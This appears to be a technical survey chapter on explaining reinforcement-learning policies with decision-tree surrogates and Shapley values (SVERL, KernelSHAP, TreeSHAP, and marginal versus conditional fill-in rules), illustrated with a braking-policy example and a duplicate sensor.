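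The difficulty is that one layer of 16 units has 65,536 patterns, and each further unit doubles the count. Most of these patterns cannot occur, however. With two input features, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions. Logemann and Veith (2024), in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, therefore check whether any input could reach a branch before adding it. This makes their trees much smaller while keeping them exact, but the number of regions still grows quickly with more units and features.

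Logemann and Veith, who work on controllers for power grids, object that sampled trees cover only what the agent has done so far. Exact conversion avoids this problem but requires full access to the weights. The result is also hard to read again, because the regions are many-sided shapes with as many dimensions as there are features. Logemann and Veith therefore summarise each region by the largest box that fits inside it. In their two-dimensional illustration, the box fills 59.4% of the region.

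### Unstable splits

Small changes in the data can change a tree's tests, and because CART never revises an earlier choice, a different root changes everything below it. In the braking example, distance and speed tie for the first test, so one sample of driving may put distance at the root and another speed. If both trees stop after one test, the first brakes inside 20 metres and the second brakes above 10 m/s. Each agrees with the policy on 75% of inputs, but they agree with each other on only half, because they make their mistakes on different inputs.

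Bastani and colleagues measured this effect in 2017 on a model that predicts diabetes risk. They extracted ten trees from the same model and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 20,000 fresh samples for each split, 67% of nodes matched under their method, compared with 25% for born-again trees. With 2,000 samples, the figures were 52% and 22%. They also proved that their tree converges to a fixed tree as the number of samples grows, if no two candidate splits tie exactly. The braking policy does not meet that condition at the root, where distance and speed tie even with unlimited data.

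Oblique trees also vary between runs. Engelhardt and colleagues grew ten each time, from different random starting points, and kept the one with the highest return. That is a sensible way to get a good controller, but an analyst who wants to know which features matter would learn more from all ten, because one tree can't show how much they vary.

Trees with different tests can still behave almost identically. The 50-leaf tree that divides distance into slabs and the one that divides speed into slabs each match the braking policy on 99% of inputs, so they agree with each other on at least 98%, even though hardly any of their nodes correspond. Stable tests can also mislead. If a program always breaks ties by column order and the second sensor's column comes first, it will pick that sensor every time.

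## Shapley values of a policy's decisions

An analyst can compute Shapley values from a network's own outputs, without fitting a tree. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together. The party with 2 seats is therefore as useful to a partner as either of the others, and each party's Shapley value is one third.

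### Dividing the credit for a decision

For a policy, the players are the features, and the payoff can be the probability that the policy takes a certain action. The characteristic function $f(C)$ gives the payoff when only the features in the set $C$ are known. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big].$$

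The difference in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $C$ are already known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what feature $i$ adds over every order of revealing the features.

With distance and speed as its only inputs, the braking policy brakes at 10 metres and 15 m/s because 10 is less than twice 15. If neither input is known, the probability of braking is 0.5. It is 0.75 given either the distance or the speed alone, and 1 given both.

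| Order | Distance adds | Speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Speed first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The credits can be unequal, and some can be negative. At 30 metres and 18 m/s the policy also brakes. The probability of braking is 0.25 given the distance alone and 0.9 given the speed alone, so distance gets a credit of −0.075 and speed gets 0.575. Distance has a negative credit because an obstacle 30 metres away makes braking, the action the policy takes, less likely than average.

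Distance and speed are independent in this example, so the credits are the same whether the analyst fills in an unknown feature from all states (the marginal version) or only from states that match the known features (the conditional version). The two versions would give different credits if the second distance sensor were included.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which for a policy amount to the following:

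- **Efficiency.** The credits add up to the payoff with everything known minus the payoff with nothing known. In the first example, 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.5.
- **Symmetry.** Two features get the same credit if they add the same amount to every set of other features.
- **Nullity.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If an agent picks at random between two policies at each step, a feature's credit is the weighted average of its credits under the two.

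Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies those three and still gives credit to a feature that adds nothing. Nullity is also the axiom that matters most for finding irrelevant inputs.

The formula seems to match many people's sense of fairness. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small tree in which having both a fever and a cough raises a patient's risk score from 20 to 80. They asked each person to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split, which is the Shapley answer. But the axioms only determine how to divide a payoff, and a reinforcement-learning agent has several payoffs that could be divided.

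### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced the SVERL framework in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in 2025. It applies Shapley values to the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes.

For behaviour, the payoff is the probability $\pi(s,a)$ that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The characteristic function is the average of that probability over the visited states $S$ that share the known values:

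$$f_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

Among all policies that see only the features in $C$, this average is the closest to the full policy in mean squared error.

For outcomes, the payoff is the return that the agent collects. The agent follows the averaged policy whenever it is in state $s$ and its normal policy everywhere else, and the characteristic function is its expected return from $s$:

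$$f_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s,\ \text{features outside } C \text{ hidden in } s\big].$$

For predictions, the payoff is an estimate $\hat V(s)$ of the return, which may come from the agent or from an observer. The agent's behaviour stays the same throughout, and only the estimate loses information:

$$f_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

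Beechey and colleagues compare the three on a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and shows 10 miles to the destination. The sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car turns right and then left. Each turn costs one point and arriving earns ten, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip with a return of −1.

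| Payoff | First junction: nothing known → both known | Credit to each feature | Second junction: nothing known → both known | Credit to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.5 → 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return collected) | 8 → 8 | 0 | 4 → 9 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | 8.5 → 8 | −0.25 | 8.5 → 9 | 0.25 |

The two features are the direction and the distance on the sign. They share the credit equally because either is enough to tell the junctions apart. At the first junction the sign determines which way the car turns, but both turns lead to the same return, so the outcome credit is zero. The prediction credit is negative there because the expected return with 10 miles to go is below the average of 8.5.

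Only the behaviour row is relevant to the input boundary. A feature can change the action without changing the return, as the first junction shows. *BXRL* (2026) points out that a feature central to how the environment works can also get zero outcome credit, if knowing it doesn't help the agent choose. If the robot vacuum cleaner could sense rugs but had no better action when it met one, a rug could greatly reduce its return and still get no outcome credit.

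Behaviour credit should be computed from a quantity that makes sense to average. Several earlier projects ran SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, on the number of the chosen action. If 0 means left, 1 means straight on and 2 means right, the average of left and right is straight on, which the policy may never choose. SVERL avoids this by averaging the probability of each action separately. For continuous actions such as engine thrust, an average action makes sense, and SVERL uses it as the payoff.

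### Why a value estimate does not explain an action

Other projects ran SHAP on the agent's value function, for example in traffic-signal control and emergency control of power grids. The resulting Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the value function's prediction, but they are easy to mistake for the reasons behind an action.

Beechey and colleagues showed the problem in 2023 with a two-by-two grid where the best move is always north. Moving north has a Q-value of 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row, so the average is 8.5. In a lower square, learning the row changes the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the column is already known. The row's Shapley value is therefore −0.5. But the agent moves north in every square, so the row doesn't affect its choice of move.

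The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimated return is zero in every position. All nine squares get zero credit, including the two that hold the opponent's marks and force the agent to block.

When a policy chooses between two actions, it is better to compute Shapley values for the difference between their Q-values than for either Q-value alone, because the sign of the difference determines the action. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's Shapley value for the difference is its Shapley value for one Q-value minus that for the other, and any equal contribution to both cancels out.

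Suppose again that the braking policy's gap is $2v - d$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that when a formula is linear and its features are independent, each feature's credit is its weight times its deviation from its average. With averages of 10 m/s and 20 metres, speed gets $2(v-10)$ and distance gets $20-d$. At 15 m/s and 10 metres, both get 10.

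### Computing the values from queries

The formula requires the value of the characteristic function for every set of features. There are 65,536 sets for 16 features and about $10^{15}$ for 50, and computing each value requires averaging over many states. Exact computation is therefore infeasible for most policies.

Sampling is the simplest way around this. The analyst picks a random order of the features and a random recorded state. Features that come before feature $i$ in the order keep their actual values, and those after it take their values from the recorded state. The analyst queries the network twice, first with the actual value of feature $i$ and then with its value from the recorded state, and subtracts the second output from the first. The average difference over many repetitions converges to the Shapley value. If the output is 1 when the network brakes and 0 otherwise, each difference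 is −1, 0 or 1, so 10,000 repetitions give a standard error of at most 0.01.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets similar accuracy from fewer queries by estimating all the credits together. It works like this:

1. Choose a number of feature sets.
2. For each set, keep the known features at their actual values, fill in the others from recorded states, and average the network's outputs.
3. Fit a linear formula to those averages, with one term per feature that counts only when the feature is known.

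The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values, provided that each set $C$ has the weight

$$w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

With 16 features, a set of one feature has 3,432 times the weight of a set of eight. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the credits to add up to the right total. In the braking example, the remaining two sets have equal weight, and the fit gives 0.25 to each feature.

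*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) also shows that the regression returns the Shapley values when it includes every set. It notes that Lundberg and Lee's simulations came close to the exact values with far fewer sets. Explaining one decision still takes 200,000 queries with 2,000 sets and 100 recorded states to fill in the inputs outside each set.

KernelSHAP works with any model the analyst can query. Lundberg and Lee also describe Deep SHAP, which passes credits backwards through a network's layers. It is faster but requires access to the weights.

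### Exact values for a tree

Decision trees allow a much faster calculation. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, uses the tree's tests to work out the payoff for each set of features. At a test on a known feature, it follows the branch that the input takes. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way.

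If the method did this separately for every set, the time would grow in proportion to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves in the largest tree and $M$ the number of features. TreeSHAP instead tracks all the sets at once as it moves down the tree, so its time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the maximum depth. For a tree with 50 features, 1,800 leaves and a depth of 15, like those fitted to the communication policies, $TL2^M$ is about $2 \times 10^{18}$ and $TLD^2$ is about 400,000. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

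They also found a flaw in measuring a feature's importance by how often a tree tests it, or by how much those tests reduce impurity in total. They built two small trees that use fever and cough as inputs, and made cough matter more in the second. Cough moved to the root of that tree, but both measures gave it less importance than in the first, a problem Shapley values don't have.

Running TreeSHAP on a surrogate tree fitted to a policy is fast and gives exact Shapley values for the tree, but these values can be badly wrong for the network. For example, the four-leaf braking tree with distance at the root has speed thresholds of about 6.3 and 13.7 m/s. At 10 metres and 15 m/s, it brakes, as the network does. Given only the distance, the tree's probability of braking is about 0.69. Given only the speed, it is 1, because 15 m/s is above both speed thresholds.

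| Model explained, at 10 metres and 15 m/s | Credit to distance | Credit to speed |
|---|---|---|
| The braking policy itself | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four-leaf tree with distance at the root | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Four-leaf tree with speed at the root | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Both trees take the same action as the policy here, and each agrees with it on 86.6% of inputs. But they rank the two features in opposite orders, and which tree CART builds is a matter of chance. The result is even worse if the tree tests the second distance sensor rather than the first, because TreeSHAP then gives all of the credit for distance to a sensor the network ignores instead of the one it uses.

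Running KernelSHAP on the network avoids this error because every payoff comes from the network's outputs. However, it introduces sampling error and requires many more queries.

### Learned estimators

KernelSHAP has to be rerun for every decision. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to produce SVERL's credits for any state immediately.

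It trains two networks to explain behaviour. The first takes a visited state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once features are masked, so its best prediction is the average of the policy's action probabilities over those states, which is exactly the characteristic function. The second network takes a complete state and an action and outputs a credit for every feature. It learns from the first network's outputs, using KernelSHAP's weights, and a final correction makes the credits sum to the required total. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return when the agent has partial information in one state.

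Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The smallest version has eight features and 53 states, so they could compute the exact values for comparison. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome characteristic functions and for the outcome credits. A mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1, which is large for a credit of 0.25, but 0.01 is only an upper limit. Errors in the first network also affect the credits, which were less accurate when the second network learned from approximate payoffs instead of exact ones.

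Exact checks soon become impractical. A version with 15 features and more than 100,000 states was about the limit for behaviour and prediction, and outcomes were already infeasible. Beechey and Şimşek also trained the method on three much larger versions, where they could check only whether training settled down:

| Features | States (at least) | Training updates for the behaviour credits | Final loss, behaviour credits | Final loss, outcome credits |
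|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 731,000 | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 784,000 | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 712,000 | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

The number of updates hardly changes as the game grows, which is encouraging. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the amount of computation depended mainly on the number of states and very little on the number of features. But the losses in the table measure how well the second network fits the first network's approximations, not the error against the true Shapley values, so a loss can be low even if those approximations are poor. The outcome losses are in units of squared return, so they can't be compared directly with the behaviour losses.

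One explanation from the largest game at least looks sensible. The agent was about to make its fifth guess. The most influential features came from guesses two to four, which were enough to narrow the code down to rearrangements of the same four letters. The empty rows for later guesses got almost no credit.

A variant of FastSVERL drops the first network. Each time it needs a payoff, it draws a single visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. Each payoff is very noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the smallest game, this variant halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact payoffs. It still depends on a good sample of visited states. Beechey and Şimşek note that such a sample is hard to get when states are continuous, because a recording covers a continuous space only sparsely.

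### From credits to thresholds

A Shapley value describes one decision in one state, and it doesn't show how far the state is from an action boundary. For the braking policy, distance and speed each get a value of 0.25 in two different states. In the first, at 10 metres and 15 m/s, the obstacle would have to be 20 metres further away before the policy stopped braking. In the second, at 19 metres and 10.5 m/s, it would have to be only 2 metres further away.

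Zero credit doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant either. At 28 metres and 16 m/s, learning the distance lowers the probability of braking by 0.2 if it comes first and raises it by 0.2 if it comes second, so its credit is zero. Yet the car would stop braking if the distance rose above 32 metres.

Beechey and colleagues warn that the credits don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the output would change if somebody set a feature to a different value. It is easy to invent plausible explanations for the credits. For example, Beechey and colleagues explained in their 2023 paper why a simulated taxi's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal position, but reported in 2025 that they had accidentally swapped the two.

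Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour credits always average to zero over the visited states, because the positive and negative credits cancel. Summary plots therefore rank features by their average absolute credit. This gives an order of importance but no threshold for deciding which features the policy uses.

Analysts plot a feature's credit against its value, with one dot per state. Lundberg and colleagues, who call this a SHAP dependence plot, made one for a model of mortality risk trained on data from 9,932 people. It had blood pressure on the horizontal axis and its credit on the vertical axis. The dots spread out vertically because people with the same blood pressure got different credits. Colouring the dots by age showed that the credits differed because the model treated high blood pressure as a bigger risk in younger people.

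For a policy, an analyst would look for a value at which the credit suddenly jumps or changes sign. The braking policy shows how this can go wrong. In general, its credit for distance is

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{d}{40} - \frac{v}{20} + b\right),$$

where $b$ is 1 if the policy brakes and 0 if it doesn't. With dots for all distances and speeds, the plot is a sloping band. The band is 0.5 high at every distance, and its centre falls in a straight line from 0.5 at 0 metres to −0.5 at 40 metres. There is no jump anywhere, even though every decision in the plot comes from a sharp rule. The centre crosses zero at 20 metres, which is the braking threshold only at 10 m/s.

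The jumps appear when the analyst plots one speed at a time:

| Speed | Braking threshold | Distance credit just inside the threshold | Distance credit just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 metres | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 m/s | 20 metres | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 15 m/s | 30 metres | 0 | −0.5 |

The jump is 0.5 at every speed and always falls at the threshold. The change of sign is less reliable. It matches the threshold at speeds from 5 to 15 m/s, but at 18 m/s the credit turns negative at 24 metres, even though the car still brakes at distances up to 36 metres.

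Speed is easy to identify as the feature to hold fixed when there are only two features. With 16, the analyst would have to find out which of the other 15 affect the threshold, and few recorded states would share the same values for all of them. Colouring the dots can reveal features that affect the threshold, one at a time. Once the analyst has a candidate, querying the network directly along that line locates the switch more precisely than the plot can.

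Lundberg and colleagues also show how to split each credit into a main effect, which belongs to one feature, and interaction effects, which pairs of features share. Plotting only the main effect removes most of the vertical spread, but in the braking example it also removes the threshold. The main effect of distance there is the straight line $0.5 - d/40$, and the whole jump goes into the interaction with speed.

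Using the score gap $2v - d$ as the payoff also gives a clean plot. The credit for distance is then the average distance minus the actual distance, so the points fall exactly on a line. The line crosses zero at 20 metres because that is the average distance in the data. If the recorded distances averaged 30 metres, the same network would give a line that crosses zero at 30 metres.

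## What it means for a feature to be absent

A neural network needs a number for every input, so an analyst cannot run the braking policy on a speed alone. But the Shapley formula requires the policy's output "given only the speed", so the analyst has to fill in the missing distances from some source. Different sources can produce different credits for the same network in the same state.

### Four rules for the missing values

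Let $s$ be the state to explain, $C$ the set of known features and $\bar C$ the set of unknown ones. Then $\pi(s_C, z_{\bar C})$ is the policy's output when the known features have their values from $s$ and the unknown ones have their values from another state $z$. For the braking policy, the output is 1 if it brakes and 0 if it continues.

With a fixed baseline, the analyst picks one reference state $b$ and copies every missing value from it:

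$$f(C) = \pi(s_C, b_{\bar C}).$$

Under the marginal rule, the missing values come from recorded states $S$ drawn at random, whatever the known values are, and the analyst averages the outputs:

$$f(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(s_C, S_{\bar C})\big].$$

Under the conditional rule, the average covers only states that match the known values:

$$f(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

This rule also goes by the name "on-manifold", because its inputs stay on the data manifold, the set of states that can really occur. Under the causal rule, the analyst imagines setting the known features by hand in the world and letting the other features respond:

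$$f(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\big].$$

The symbol $do$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks a value that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody observes.

Suppose only the first distance sensor is known, and it reads 10 metres. The network then receives different inputs under each rule:

| Rule | First sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 10 m | baseline reading | baseline speed |
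| Marginal | 10 m | any recorded reading | any recorded speed |
| Conditional | 10 m | 10 m | speeds recorded at 10 m |
| Causal | 10 m | depends on what drives the second sensor | depends on what drives the speed |

Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional", which makes it easy to confuse with the causal one. Under the marginal rule, the analyst changes only the first sensor's input to 10 metres, whereas under the causal rule the analyst moves the obstacle to 10 metres, which changes the readings of both sensors.

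### The duplicate sensor

Take the braking policy at 10 metres and 15 m/s, with the second sensor now included. The network receives its reading but ignores it. The marginal and conditional rules give these probabilities of braking:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First sensor | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second sensor | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Speed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both sensors | 0.75 | 0.75 |
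| First sensor and speed | 1 | 1 |
| Second sensor and speed | 0.75 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where the second sensor is known and the first is not. Under the conditional rule, a second reading of 10 metres implies a first reading of 10 metres. Under the marginal rule it implies nothing. Averaging over the six orders of revealing the features gives the Shapley values:

| Rule | First sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
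|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional rule, the sensor that comes earlier in the order gets the full 0.25 credit for distance, and the other gets none. Each sensor comes earlier in half of the orders, so an input that the network does not use gets as much credit as the one it uses.

A fixed baseline always gives the second sensor zero as well. The trouble with this rule is the baseline itself, as three choices show for the same decision:

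| Baseline distance and speed | Credit to distance | Credit to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m, 10 m/s | 1 | 0 |
| 0 m, 0 m/s | 0 | 1 |
| 5 m, 15 m/s | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the policy already brakes at the baseline, so there is no difference in output to divide among the features. The middle row uses a common default baseline, all zeros, which for this car means touching the obstacle at a standstill. Each row correctly accounts for the difference between the policy's output here and its output at that row's baseline, but a list of relevant features shouldn't depend on the analyst's choice of baseline.

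### The case for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then used the marginal one in KernelSHAP as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal rule. They worried that other researchers would mistakenly try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

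One argument for using the marginal average is that the network is a physical system whose inputs cause its output. Those inputs are the numbers fed to the program, which are distinct from the true features of an object. Setting one number by hand doesn't change the others, so they keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is the average over that distribution. The analyst doesn't need to know how obstacles, sensors and speeds affect each other in the world.

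Janzing and colleagues illustrate the point with a function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ whose two inputs are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the conditional rule assigns 0.25 to each input, while the marginal rule assigns 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

The conditional result is consistent with Nullity, the axiom that a feature which adds nothing to the characteristic function gets zero. The characteristic function here is the conditional average, and learning $x_2$ changes that average even though $x_2$ never changes the output. The axiom therefore guarantees zero for an unused input only if the filling-in rule keeps that input from changing the characteristic function.

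The marginal rule can also give different results for networks that drive identically. The table below compares five braking networks at 10 metres and 15 m/s. They take the same action whenever the sensors agree, and the sensors always agree in ordinary driving.

| What the network compares with $2v$ | Marginal credit: first sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
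| Second reading | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average reading | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.292 |
| Smaller reading | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.240 |
| First reading, but it always brakes if the two disagree | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The conditional credits are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25 for all five.

The marginal rule gets this resolution by querying the network on impossible states. Four of the eight feature sets contain exactly one of the two sensors, and for those sets the network receives readings that disagree. A model can behave differently on such inputs than it does on real ones. In the last row, a fault response that never occurs in normal driving lowers the credit for speed from 0.25 to 0.167.

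### The case for the conditional rule

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) see these impossible queries as the clearest reason to avoid the marginal rule. The marginal credits average in whatever the network does with inputs it never trained on.

One experiment tested the marginal and conditional rules on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value. In 1% of the points, the first five features showed the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found these points perfectly, and a correct explanation had to give the five largest credits to those five features. The marginal rule failed on a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and on two thirds at the highest, while the conditional rule failed much less often. The marginal rule was creating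 outliers itself, because combining half of one normal point with half of another often produces a contradictory point, which the detector flags.

This experiment provides strong evidence about explanations of why a particular point is unusual. A detector of unusual points responds to disagreement among its inputs, as the braking network with the fault response does. Marginal credits are hard to interpret for such functions.

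Another experiment by Frye and colleagues supports the conditional rule only for some purposes. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained a second version with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal credit for sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional credits stayed similar. Frye and colleagues count the zero as a failure, because the second network's decisions are about as biased as the first's. That is a good objection to using the marginal rule in a fairness audit. But the second network had stopped responding to that input and was getting the same information from others, so the zero is the correct result for someone who wants to know which inputs the network uses.

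They also showed that when a model is accurate, a feature's conditional credit measures how well it predicts the outcome. They trained a random forest, a large collection of trees, to predict LSD use from whether people had taken ten other drugs. Then they trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages matched the conditional credits of the original forest. A duplicate sensor can therefore receive conditional credit, because it predicts braking as well as the original does.

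Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional rule in SVERL, averaging over the states the agent visits. Two networks that act alike in every visited state also visit the same states equally often, so they get identical credits. SVERL would therefore give all five braking networks the same credits, even with unlimited data and exact computation.

Conditional averages are also harder to obtain and usually need a separately trained model, like the one Beechey and Şimşek use in FastSVERL. TreeSHAP does not fully follow the conditional rule. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that a tree holds no information about features it doesn't test. If a surrogate tree tests only the first sensor, TreeSHAP gives the second a value of zero.

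### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the question. The marginal rule suits questions about a particular model, and the conditional rule suits questions about the process that produced the data.

They give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features converted to a probability, to predict default on real loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, in each order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal credit in a weighted sum is exactly how much the sum falls when that feature is set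 to its average. But the experiment does show how much smaller an applicant's reduction in predicted risk could be if they followed the conditional ranking, which can give credit to features that the model doesn't use.

For questions about data, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal credit, because it gave some credit to genes the Lasso had dropped, which would help a biologist choose genes for further tests. The marginal rule recovered more when the model spread its weights over correlated features.

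An analyst who wants to know which inputs a policy uses should start with the marginal rule, because the question is about the model. The conditional rule is still useful for describing what information the agent's normal behaviour correlates with, but a positive credit under that rule is not evidence that the network uses the input.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if some features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another), no ranking of features can always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair in order. One training run may produce a network that relies on the first of two correlated sensors, and another run a network that relies on the second, so a ranking that reflects the network has to change too. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Switching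 to conditional credits does not help when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

One recommendation is to average the credits over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie between features that cannot be separated. This would be wrong for an analyst studying one finished policy. If that policy uses only the first sensor, mud on the second is harmless, even if other training runs might have produced policies that use the second.

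### Causal credits and a robot lever

*Causal Shapley values* can credit a feature for its effects on other features as well as for its direct effect on the output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which introduced the method, divides each credit into these direct and indirect parts. For the braking policy at 10 metres and 15 m/s, the total credit depends on how the sensors are connected:

| Connection between the sensors | First sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
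|---|---|---|---|
| Each measures the obstacle separately | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The second copies the first | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The first copies the second | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The last row makes sense for an engineer, because a fault in the second sensor would then reach the network through the first. But the network is the same in all three rows. An analyst who wants to find only the inputs the network itself uses can keep the direct part, which is zero for the second sensor in every row.

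*Beyond Shapley* (2026) describes asymmetric Shapley values, which instead use causal knowledge to give more weight to orders in which causes come before their effects. If the first sensor copies the second and the analyst allows only such orders, the conditional rule gives all the distance credit, 0.25, to the second sensor, which the network ignores, and zero to the first.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared causal Shapley values with KernelSHAP's marginal ones on a real robot. They trained a neural policy in simulation to move a lever to a target angle with a robotic arm. Its eight inputs were three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from gripper to lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Three outputs moved the joints and a fourth opened or closed the gripper.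 They recorded 15 episodes on the physical arm and explained the policy's decisions at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

The joint angles and the two distances contain much of the same information, because the joints determine where the gripper is. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, which accounted for more than half of the total credit for three of the four outputs while the arm was pulling. The causal method generally gave more to the joint angles, which Remman and colleagues had placed before the distances in the causal order.

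Remman and colleagues preferred the causal credits as closer to human intuition, since a controller needs the joints' positions to move them. Their preference is weak evidence that the causal credits are better, because the chosen order of features moves credit towards the joints almost by construction, and the comparison covers three moments with no independent check on what the network used. At the moment of grasping, the causal method also gave the lever's current angle the least credit overall, which is counterintuitive because the lever's position should matter a good deal when the gripper is about to close on it. They suggest that some of the angle's credit had moved to features earlier in the order.

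The software also required them to state causal relations they did not believe. The target angle affects none of the other inputs, but it needed a place in the causal order, so they put it first and relied on the data to show no effect. The order also implied that the joint angles influence the gripper opening, which they noted was not necessarily true.

### Kumar and colleagues' objections

Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values as a general measure of feature importance. Their main argument has three premises:

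1. An analyst has to choose between a conditional rule and a marginal one.
2. Conditional credits require a model of how the features are related, and they change with the list of features the analyst includes.
3. Marginal credits depend on the network's responses to inputs unlike any in its training data.

The second premise holds even when the added feature is a perfect copy. At 30 metres and 18 m/s, with one distance sensor on the list, speed gets 0.575 and distance gets −0.075. If the analyst adds a duplicate sensor, the conditional rule gives speed 0.633 and each sensor −0.067. The policy and its driving are unchanged, but speed's credit has risen and the total for distance has fallen from −0.075 to −0.133.

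For the third premise, Kumar and colleagues consider a model with inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3$. Replacing $x_3$ alone almost always produces an input in which $x_3$ no longer equals $x_1 x_2$.

In reply to this argument, Chen and colleagues accept that the rules differ but deny that this is a critical flaw, because each rule can be used to answer a question someone might have. This is an argument against the claim that Shapley values are never suitable, though they concede that no single version suits every purpose. The third premise is also weaker when the question is about a broken sensor rather than normal driving.

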